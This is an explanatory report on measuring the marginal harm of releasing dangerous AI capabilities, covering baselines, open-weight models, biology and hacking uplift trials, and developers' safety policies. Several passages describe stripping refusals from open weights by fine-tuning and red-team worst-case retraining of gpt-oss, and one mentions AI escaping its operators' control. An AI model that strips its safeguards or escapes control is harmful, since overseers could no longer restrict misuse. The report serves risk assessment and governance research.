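# Estimating the harm from making dangerous AI capabilities widely available

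## What is being estimated, and against which baseline

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) release systems that can help with harmful work as well as useful work. A model that helps a company find and fix flaws in its software can help an intruder find the same flaws. Estimating the harm from such a release means estimating its *marginal harm*, which is the harm that occurs with the capability available minus the harm that would have occurred without it. Writers usually call this marginal risk when the harm has not yet happened. Developers need the estimate when they decide how to release a model, and governments need it when they decide whether to restrict one. Nobody can measure marginal harm directly, because only one of the two situations happens.

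A recent release shows the difficulty. On 4 November 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the parameters of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models (Metro Libre, *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*). People all over the world could then download, change and run it. Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the training material to make the release safer. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precaution (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

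Suppose, with invented figures, that the world records 1,000 serious intrusions in the year before Kimi's release and 1,300 in the year after. The effect of the release is the difference between 1,300 and the number that would have occurred without it. That number might have been 1,250, since other developers brought out capable models in the same months and criminals were still learning to use the ones they had, in which case the release added 50 intrusions. Or it might have been 1,350, and the release prevented 50 because administrators used the model to patch old software. The yearly totals can't show which is true. Comparing countries would normally help, but the files became available everywhere on the same day, so there is no country without the model to compare against.

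### Open-weight and closed models

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an *open-weight model*, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its weights, the numbers set during training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and pipeline. A *closed model* is available only through its developer's service, where the developer can watch what users do and cut them off. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart: more people get access, users can customise the model more deeply, they can run it on their own hardware, the developer cannot withdraw it, and the developer cannot monitor its use.

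These properties make the harm harder to estimate. A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once released, so an estimate has to cover every year in which the files circulate. The developer also has no usage records. The model used to cause harm may differ from the one the developer tested, because a few steps of fine-tuning (brief further training) can often remove the refusals that safety training put in. Tse and colleagues conclude that assessors should look at the most that a well-resourced user could extract from the weights.

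Even the release date only roughly marks when a model's effects begin. The IT之家 article *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, which is far more than a single consumer machine can handle. At first, therefore, only organisations with servers can run the model themselves. A professional team at one of them can remove the safeguards and publish the altered copy, which others can then run without special skill. Part of the effect of a November release may therefore come the following summer, through a model with a different name.

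### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

Statisticians have a notation for this problem, which Jerzy Neyman devised for randomised experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended to data from outside experiments. Write H₁ for the harm that occurs over some period if the release goes ahead, and H₀ for the harm over the same period if it does not. These are the two *potential outcomes*, and

marginal harm = H₁ − H₀.

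After Moonshot published the weights, people could in principle count H₁, but H₀ became a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened otherwise. Researchers running a drug trial also can't observe how a treated patient would have fared without the drug. They instead use a *comparison group* of patients who did not get it, and with enough patients the average difference between the groups is reliable. A worldwide release is like a trial with only one patient, so it has no comparison group. Any estimate of its effect has to take H₀ from somewhere else: from people in a laboratory who worked without the model, from a period or place in which access was cut off, from another technology, or from an expert's judgement.

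For rare disasters, counting would not settle the matter even if both worlds were visible. A model might double the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic, and in most years neither world would have one. Analysts therefore compare *expected harm*, an average over the ways in which events could turn out:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

A release can change any of the three terms. More people may try a crime that now looks feasible or cheap. Those who try may succeed more often, or do more damage when they succeed, for example by attacking a thousand firms instead of ten. Because the terms multiply, a 10% rise in each raises the product by 33%. The terms can also move in opposite directions. If a model draws in amateurs, the average attempt may become less likely to succeed while the total harm grows, so a falling success rate does not prove that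 a release was harmless.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows this scheme. It first assigns a value to every term of a scenario as if language models did not exist, using historical frequencies, incident reports and specialists' comments, and then estimates what the models add. The method works for crimes that people already commit, but it fits poorly where AI is the source of the danger, as when a system escapes its operators' control, because there is no earlier rate to start from.

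Studies should report the difference in absolute units. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that heart attacks kill vastly more people than sharks do, so a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is a much greater loss than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If a study reports only a percentage improvement, readers can't tell how much the improvement matters.

An estimate of marginal harm should also count defensive use. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can run open weights on their own infrastructure to look for vulnerabilities and respond to incidents, without depending on a handful of closed providers. Moonshot made a similar case for Kimi K3.1 Pro, adding that such models could help to secure older systems that get little attention. If defenders gain more than attackers do, H₁ is smaller than H₀ and the marginal harm is negative. *Open Technical Problems in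 Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions other benefits that a harm estimate leaves out, including innovation, research on AI safety, flexible adoption and wider access. A complete case for or against a release has to weigh these as well as the marginal harm.

### The six steps of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues

Safety engineers in transport and nuclear energy already compared new systems with existing ones. In the debate over open models, the marginal approach comes largely from Kapoor and colleagues, who adapted it in February 2024 from threat modelling in computer security. They complained that the two sides were answering different questions. One study would show that an open language model gave accurate information about dangerous pathogens, its critics would reply that the information was already on the internet, and both could be right. The paper proposes putting any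 claim about a particular kind of misuse through six steps.

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. A lone hacker and a state agency call for separate analyses.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People made fake sexual images with Photoshop long before image generators, and by 2020 users of one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
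3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, criminal law and the removal of images by online platforms.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk once those defences have done their work.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition, including with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete analysis can still be correct, but it cannot show on its own that open models raise the risk. They also worked through two cases. For fake sexual images, they found considerable marginal risk, because users could fine-tune open models to depict a specific person and non-experts could then use the result. For the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, they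 found the risk low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at it with open models, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

That second finding describes the open models of early 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading example. By late 2026, an open-weight developer was deleting training data to limit its model's hacking skills, and the model still solved four-fifths of the company's test problems. The framework has held up better than its results, as one would expect of a method whose fourth step requires current evidence. The paper acknowledges that the framework cannot weigh harms against benefits, account for what is lost by withholding a model, or address kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

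### Compared with what?

In their definition, Kapoor and colleagues ask what open models add relative to earlier technology, closed models, or some other relevant situation. Each of these is a *baseline*, the situation with which an analyst compares the release, and the choice of baseline can completely change the answer.

The harm from a release can be estimated against a *pre-AI baseline*, a world without modern AI, or a *post-AI baseline*, the world just before the release, including the most dangerous models already available. The terms come from *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 review of developers' safety policies, which gives 2023-level technology as an example of a pre-AI baseline. The label is a little loose, since capable chatbots existed in 2023, but what matters in practice is that the baseline date stays fixed as the technology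 advances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses much the same reference point, namely what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

A developer can also compare open release with the *same model kept closed*. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later, so the model was closed for that period. This baseline separates the effect of openness from the effect of the capability. It still includes some misuse, because users also get past the safeguards of hosted models, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

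The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimate, as the scores IT之家 printed for ExploitBench, a test of cyber skills, show. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7, about 20 points more than Z.AI's GLM-5.3, whose weights are also public and which scored 54.4. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 100, and compared with that model Kimi adds no capability, only the chance to use a somewhat lower capability without supervision. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This aim implies a post-AI baseline that includes closed models, which is the baseline that makes the release look least harmful.

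Open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, according to a British government estimate cited in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If one company withholds its weights and another publishes an equivalent model six months later, the first company has only delayed access. The marginal harm of releasing the weights is then the harm done in those six months that would not have happened later. This may be small for a steady activity such as fraud, and large if defenders needed the six months to prepare.

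Measuring each release against the level of harm just before it can hide a large total increase. Suppose a type of attack caused 100 units of expected harm a year before AI, and each of ten successive releases raises the current level by 7%. The level reaches 184 after the ninth release and 197 after the tenth. A company that forbids any release adding more than 10% to the existing level would approve all ten. The tenth release adds 13 units to the level just before it, but the ten together add 97 to the pre-AI level, nearly doubling the harm. The rule would have blocked a single release that raised the level from 100 to 197, so a developer could satisfy it by splitting the same increase into smaller steps.

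With open weights, the series cannot go back down, because every earlier model remains in circulation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that individually acceptable increments can compound into a substantial total. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects using a developer's previous open release as the baseline for the next one, calling it a "slippery slope", but sees value in comparing a new model with other available models to estimate what that release adds. These positions are compatible because the figure of 13 correctly describes the tenth release and is misleading only when a company uses it to answer a question about AI as a whole.

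### Baselines in developers' safety policies

The 2025 review found that developers did not consistently specify whether their baseline was pre-AI or post-AI. It recommended that they state which they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. In 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still described a mix of baselines across the industry, in contrast to older safety-critical industries, which mostly judge a system against fixed criteria and a stable baseline.

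Some safety policies made a company's precautions depend on its rivals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found explicit or implicit references to competitors' models in the published safety frameworks of at least six of the thirteen organisations it covered. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. OpenAI had a similar clause, but it had to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read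 literally, this means that if two equally capable models could each enable the same catastrophe, neither would count as critical.

Such clauses are based on the idea that a wrongdoer who is blocked by one model will use the unguarded one instead. According to Williams and colleagues, this reasoning holds only if wrongdoers know that the unguarded model exists and what it can do, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Easy switching is doubtful if they are used to a hosted chatbot and the alternative is a set of weights that needs its own servers. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, the reasoning fails because harm grows with the number of people who use a poorly guarded model.

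A company also has to work out what its rival's model can do and how well the rival guards it, often from public statements alone. The brief argues that errors here will tend to favour relaxation, because the company making the judgement gains from it. This argument rests on incentives, and the brief documents no case of a company using such a clause.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. In the July 2026 version, the company says it had earlier promised to reduce the absolute risk of its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but leaves open whether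 the change will do good overall.

### The dispute over marginal reasoning

Critics object that marginal reasoning excuses every contributor to a large total. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, because of exposure at the other four. The five marginal harms therefore sum to zero, although the worker has cancer. Courts in some jurisdictions drop the usual test of causation in such cases and hold every owner liable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises a similar objection that, if companies may include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each can behave recklessly partly because it predicts that the others will.

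The reply is that a company considering the tenth release in the series above cannot undo the first nine. Those models are already out and nobody can recall them, so refusing the tenth leaves the world at 184, not 100. A company that attributed the full 97 to its own decision would overstate what refusing can prevent, and might give up real benefits trying to prevent harm that will happen regardless.

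The reply is arithmetically correct, but it justifies less than it seems to. H₁ covers everything that follows from a release, including other developers' reactions. If five competitors have clauses tied to the weakest safeguards on the market, a careless release may lead all five to loosen their safeguards, and any resulting harm is part of the release's marginal harm. An analyst who assumes that other developers won't react will miss it. The marginal harm also depends on who is deciding. A legislature choosing a rule for all ten releases, or a group of developers able to reach an agreement, can affect the whole 97, so their marginal comparison is with the pre-AI baseline.

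So a company and a government can apply the same method to the same model and legitimately arrive at different figures. Publishing both figures would remove much of the confusion. Anthropic's new Risk Reports are a partial step towards this. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic is to disclose in them when a model carries absolute risk but adds little to what other models already make possible.

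## Trials that compare people with and without AI

An *uplift trial* measures *uplift*, the improvement in a person's performance at a harmful or dual-use task that comes from having AI. A dual-use task is one that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly assign them to work with or without AI, give everyone the same task, and compare the results. They do this in a laboratory because a worldwide release leaves no comparison group without access to the model. The trial estimates the chance of success, which is one of the three terms in the formula for expected harm.

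### How an uplift trial works

Trials need to assign people to groups at random because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. They may be more skilled or more motivated, in which case they would have done better even without AI. Random assignment tends to balance such differences between the groups. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference in results chance alone would be likely to produce.

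Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they recruit students, professionals or members of the public as stand-ins. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such studies. The interviewees described recruitment as a central limit on how far the results apply elsewhere. Their studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

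The people without AI form the control group. In the biology trials below, they had an ordinary internet connection with AI tools blocked, which amounts to a pre-AI baseline. AI tools are hard to block because search engines now show AI answers above their results. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected the control group to cheat much more than in a drug trial, where they probably couldn't get the drug.

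Careful researchers publish their definition of success before the trial begins, so they can't later pick whichever measure gives the most striking result. They also have the work judged by people who don't know which group it came from. The volunteers always know whether they have AI, and their expectations of it may affect how they work.

Early trials assessed written answers and plans, but did not test whether people could carry out a plan. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two from 2024. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild gain in accuracy, too small to distinguish from chance. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people drew up with and without a language model. Developers have long since replaced the models used in both trials.

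### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest public trial of laboratory work ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The novices tried to teach themselves five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers told them what to achieve and gave them 39 four-hour sessions, a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no protocols or teacher.

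An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The internet group could use search engines, textbooks, videos and forums, but could not post questions. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being assigned to a group. Staff mixed the two groups' samples together before testing them, so the testers did not know which group a sample came from.

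The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The risk ratio, the AI group's rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. A ratio of 1, which would mean that AI made no difference, is well inside that range.

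Only nine people finished, so the partial results are more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the four main laboratory tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group had completed the step. They estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

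Because so few people had finished, the researchers also pooled the five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so a modest benefit is likely but not established. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result gives some confidence that there was no large effect.

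### How large an effect the trial could have found

A trial's *power* is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Power rises with the number of people in the trial and falls when successes are rare, because there are fewer successes to compare between the groups.

Suppose that AI truly doubles the chance of completing the core tasks, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The true difference is then 6.6 percentage points. If the researchers could repeat the trial many times, luck would scatter the measured difference around that value, with a standard error of

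√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.132 × 0.868 / 77) ≈ 0.048,

or 4.8 points. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test. At the usual 5% level, the measured difference has to exceed about 1.645 standard errors, or 7.9 points, to count as significant. That is more than the true difference, so the trial would miss a real doubling more often than it found one. The same calculation for other effects gives these approximate figures:

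| True effect of AI | Success rate with AI | Finishers expected among 77 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9.9% | 8 | 18% |
| 2 times | 13.2% | 10 | 39% |
| 3 times | 19.8% | 15 | 79% |
| 5 times | 33.0% | 25 | over 99% |

Researchers commonly aim for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), so the trial could reliably detect only an effect of about a tripling or more. Hong and colleagues calculated a power of 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3, where odds are successes divided by failures.

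The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters had also expected more people to finish. About 75 people per group would have been enough at the planned rates, but at the actual rate a trial would need about 250 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

The null result does not rule out a doubling of the success rate, which would double expected harm if the number of attempts and the damage per success stayed the same. It is good evidence against a fivefold increase, at least for people like the participants using mid-2025 models.

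Bigger trials are hard to organise. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors wrote that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. The author thinks the supply of skilled staff limits such trials more than money does.

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory was too small to establish much. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a particular protein, a common three-day procedure. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI and one person without it succeeded on the first attempt. If AI had no effect, chance would still give the AI group a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time.

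The second attempt narrowed the gap. The paper gives final totals of four out of five with AI and three out of five without, but the individual attempts it describes add up to only two out of five without AI. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should aim for detailed description instead of statistical power. They recommend splitting a procedure into segments, having everyone attempt each segment even after failing the one before, and recording where and why people fail. Their case for detail is persuasive because a single pass-or-fail result for a long procedure leaves out most of what happened. But someone deciding on a release also needs to know whether AI caused the differences between participants, and a description of ten people can't show that.

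### Why results on a computer look so different

Trials done entirely on a computer have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result does not show that a novice would beat an expert who had the same tools and several hours.

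The study was smaller than its headline figure suggests. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and not having it. Comparing each person's results with and without AI removes differences in ability, but the results for those questions still come from only ten people. Another 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds took the longer computing tasks and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. A few participants found some of the published test questions online.

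The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes a similar pattern. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in their probability of success is a smaller multiple. For example, if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group had, which is 2.7 times the share.

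Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both gave people models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the models don't explain the contrast with the laboratory trial. Many readers attribute the contrast to *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people acquire through practice and can't easily write down, but the evidence is mixed. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model. However, AI helped most with cell culture, which depends heavily on tacit knowledge.

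In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND published a more detailed explanation, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Participants had to choose suitable materials and a method before starting the physical work, and they could do this entirely at a screen.

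Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 12 completed the task. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The original records implied a success rate of 21%, with 44 people failing at the bench, because 56 people had requested the right materials. Many of them had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

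If all 60 had made workable choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at the physical work. Rodriguez and colleagues likewise describe 41% as an upper bound on the success rate. The reanalysis also has no new comparison group, so it explains failures within the AI group but does not provide a new estimate of uplift. It does show that novices' lack of hands-on skill does not fully explain the null result, because the models often gave bad advice and novices could not tell that it was bad.

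Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift. Their evidence is about the quality of the advice, and only another trial could show how many novices would complete the work with better advice. No published laboratory trial of comparable size has used 2026 models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), issued in November with the company's first open-weight model, describes laboratory trials for more capable models as at an early stage.

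The way novices used AI also held them back in both settings. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. However, AISI reports that in its internal laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither result shows whether more use helps, because participants chose how much to use AI. Those who used it most may have been more motivated, or they may have been struggling.

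### Trials of hacking

For hacking, the closest counterpart to the laboratory trial is one that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. In the trial, 157 people, half of them with AI chatbots and half without, attempted a series of simulated attacks. AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a whole attack. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

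Refusals explain part of the modest result. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial measured hosted models with their safeguards on, but someone with an open-weight model can remove the refusals, so these figures may underestimate the harm from publishing weights.

The trial's results also went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets a model carry out work on a computer by itself. Using models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the 2025 trial had eight hours, and they asked a chatbot for advice and then did the work themselves. By the following spring,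 they could have left most of that work to the software. However, the challenges had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may also be strengthening defence.

NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest held in November 2025 on the training platform Hack The Box, offers a much larger comparison. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 73% of the 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, and at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. But the best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

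These figures are weaker evidence of uplift than their size suggests, because teams chose whether to use AI. In a hypothetical contest where AI made no difference, strong teams might solve at least one challenge 80% of the time and weak teams 40%. If 80% of the AI teams were strong but only 15% of the human-only teams were, 72% of AI teams and 46% of human-only teams would solve at least one. That is almost exactly the gap in the real contest.

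Stronger teams seem to choose AI more often. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* describes a later Hack The Box contest, in 2026, in which 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents. Looking only at the top 5% of teams does not remove this bias, because a team's rank depends partly on how much AI helped it. Randomly assigning teams to work with or without AI would have removed it, even with a tenth as many teams.

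### Do novices or experts gain more?

The hacking results suggest that AI helps novices more than experts. Novices gained more from AI in RAND's trial, and the advantage of NeuroGrid's AI teams shrank as skill rose, though self-selection affects the NeuroGrid result. Aguirre and colleagues describe the larger gains among novices as a possible case of "skill-levelling", in which AI supplies what experts already have.

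In biology, it is less clear whether experts or novices gain more from AI. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can use a model better because they ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers, which the novices in their study failed to do. In OpenAI's 2024 study, participants with doctorates gained slightly more than students, but both gains were too small to rule out chance. The laboratory trials described above recruited only novices, so they cannot show which group gains more.

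The dispute is partly about whether to measure uplift as a ratio or as the number of added successes. If 100 novices attempt something harmful and AI raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%, their success rate triples, which adds two successes. If ten experts attempt the same thing and AI raises their chance from 30% to 50%, their rate rises by only two-thirds, but that also adds two successes. Novices can therefore have the larger uplift as a ratio while experts account for as much of the added harm, or more if their attempts do more damage. Which group matters more depends on how many of each would try and how good they already are.

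METR's post calls for pilot trials with experts now, because these trials will be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit in large numbers. If the task is to invent something new, researchers have no established protocol to judge success against, and the work needs stricter oversight.

### Proposals for a standard measure

Two trials can report very different uplift simply because they set different tasks or gave their control groups different tools. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a common design with three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The main measure would be the ratio

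U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people alone.

A value of 1 means no uplift. The AI-alone condition shows whether people contribute anything beyond passing on the model's answers. It would also have revealed early the change that made RAND's hacking trial out of date, because agents working alone can improve while people's habits stay the same.

Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that these trials should treat missing a real danger as a worse error than a false alarm, the reverse of the priority in most research. They want trials to have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that matters for safety, and suggest a fivefold uplift as an example. Hong and colleagues' trial meets that standard for a fivefold uplift, even with its low success rate, but would fall far short for a doubling. The choice of the smallest effect that matters is therefore more important than the 95%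 figure.

When a trial finds no significant effect, they recommend an *equivalence test*. The researchers state in advance what size of effect is tolerable, for example a risk ratio below 1.5, and claim safety only if the data exclude anything larger. Hong and colleagues' interval for the core tasks reaches 2.62, so their trial would fail a test with that threshold.

The ratio can also mislead when a trial is small. If nobody in the control group succeeds and somebody with AI does, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has made an impossible task possible. But it can easily happen by luck. Suppose that 10% of people can do a task whether or not they have AI, and that each group has five people, as at Los Alamos. There is then a 24% chance (0.59 × 0.41) that nobody succeeds without AI and at least one person succeeds with it, even though AI made no difference.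 Reporting the number of successes in each group alongside the ratio would guard against misreading such a result.

Paskov and colleagues collected further proposals from people who run trials. Several organisations could share a library of standard tasks and agree on what control groups may use. Developers could keep a fixed version of a model available until a trial ends, because an unannounced update can change what the trial is testing. One interviewee compared the drifting reference point to a "boiling frog" problem, because small increases can add up to a large one without being noticed, as in the earlier example of ten releases. A fixed common baseline would address this, but the control group would become increasingly artificial.

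Even a well-designed trial is slow. Four new leading models came out while Hong and colleagues' trial was running. METR's post therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker automated tests in between. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its test scores. The twice-yearly schedule relies on developers being able to tighten safeguards after a worrying result, and METR's post acknowledges that it does not work for irreversible releases. Open-weight models would need a trial before their weights are published.

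### From a trial result to the harm of a release

A randomised trial is the best available way to measure how much one model, used in one way, changes a willing volunteer's chance of completing one task. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful outcome does not rule out uplift on the others. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and did not require them to combine the tasks into a single project.

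These trials can't measure how AI changes the number of attempts, because the researchers decide how many people try. Suppose 100 people would attempt some crime without a model and 300 would with it. If each attempt is as likely to succeed as before, expected harm triples, but the trial correctly reports no uplift. RAND's hacking trial offers one hint that AI affects persistence. Novices gained most on the opening questions of each attack, and Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. But the participants had agreed to take part in a lawful exercise, and their results don't indicate how many people want to commit the crime.

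Most of these trials also use a pre-AI baseline, so they do not estimate the effect of releasing one more model. Reflection used a post-AI baseline before publishing Beam's weights. In its trial of 20 novices on a planning task, the mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Moonshot's Kimi K3. On these figures, Beam adds nothing for a novice who can already use Kimi K3, although the sample was small and the task involved no laboratory work. Reflection trained Beam to refuse harmful requests. If the novices used a version that still refused, the Beam score is weak evidence of what a modified copy could do.

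## Tests that compare a new model with those already available

Reflection's trial of Beam used another model as its control, but it still needed volunteers. In most comparisons between models, testers simply give the new model and some existing ones the same problems, and use the difference in scores as a guide to what the release would add. Because they don't have to recruit anyone, they can finish before the developer publishes the weights, when the result can still change the decision to release.

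### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, five of its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Developers had usually reported how often an open model refuses unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a determined attacker would retrain the model first, so the researchers did this themselves. One round of training stopped the model from refusing, with little loss of ability. In further rounds, they tried to make it as good as possible at biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a seven-figure computing budget who could not have built such a model from scratch.

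Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models of the time, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house tests and scored lower on the other three. On four further tests, run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. It was the strongest open model on average. In hacking, the extra training made almost no difference, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

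The comparison with o3 helps show how dangerous a new model is in absolute terms, rather than how much it adds to what the public already has. Nobody could download o3, and the biology tests used a version without refusals, which the public never had. But OpenAI had judged that o3 was below its "High" level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A model that scores below o3 is probably below that level too.

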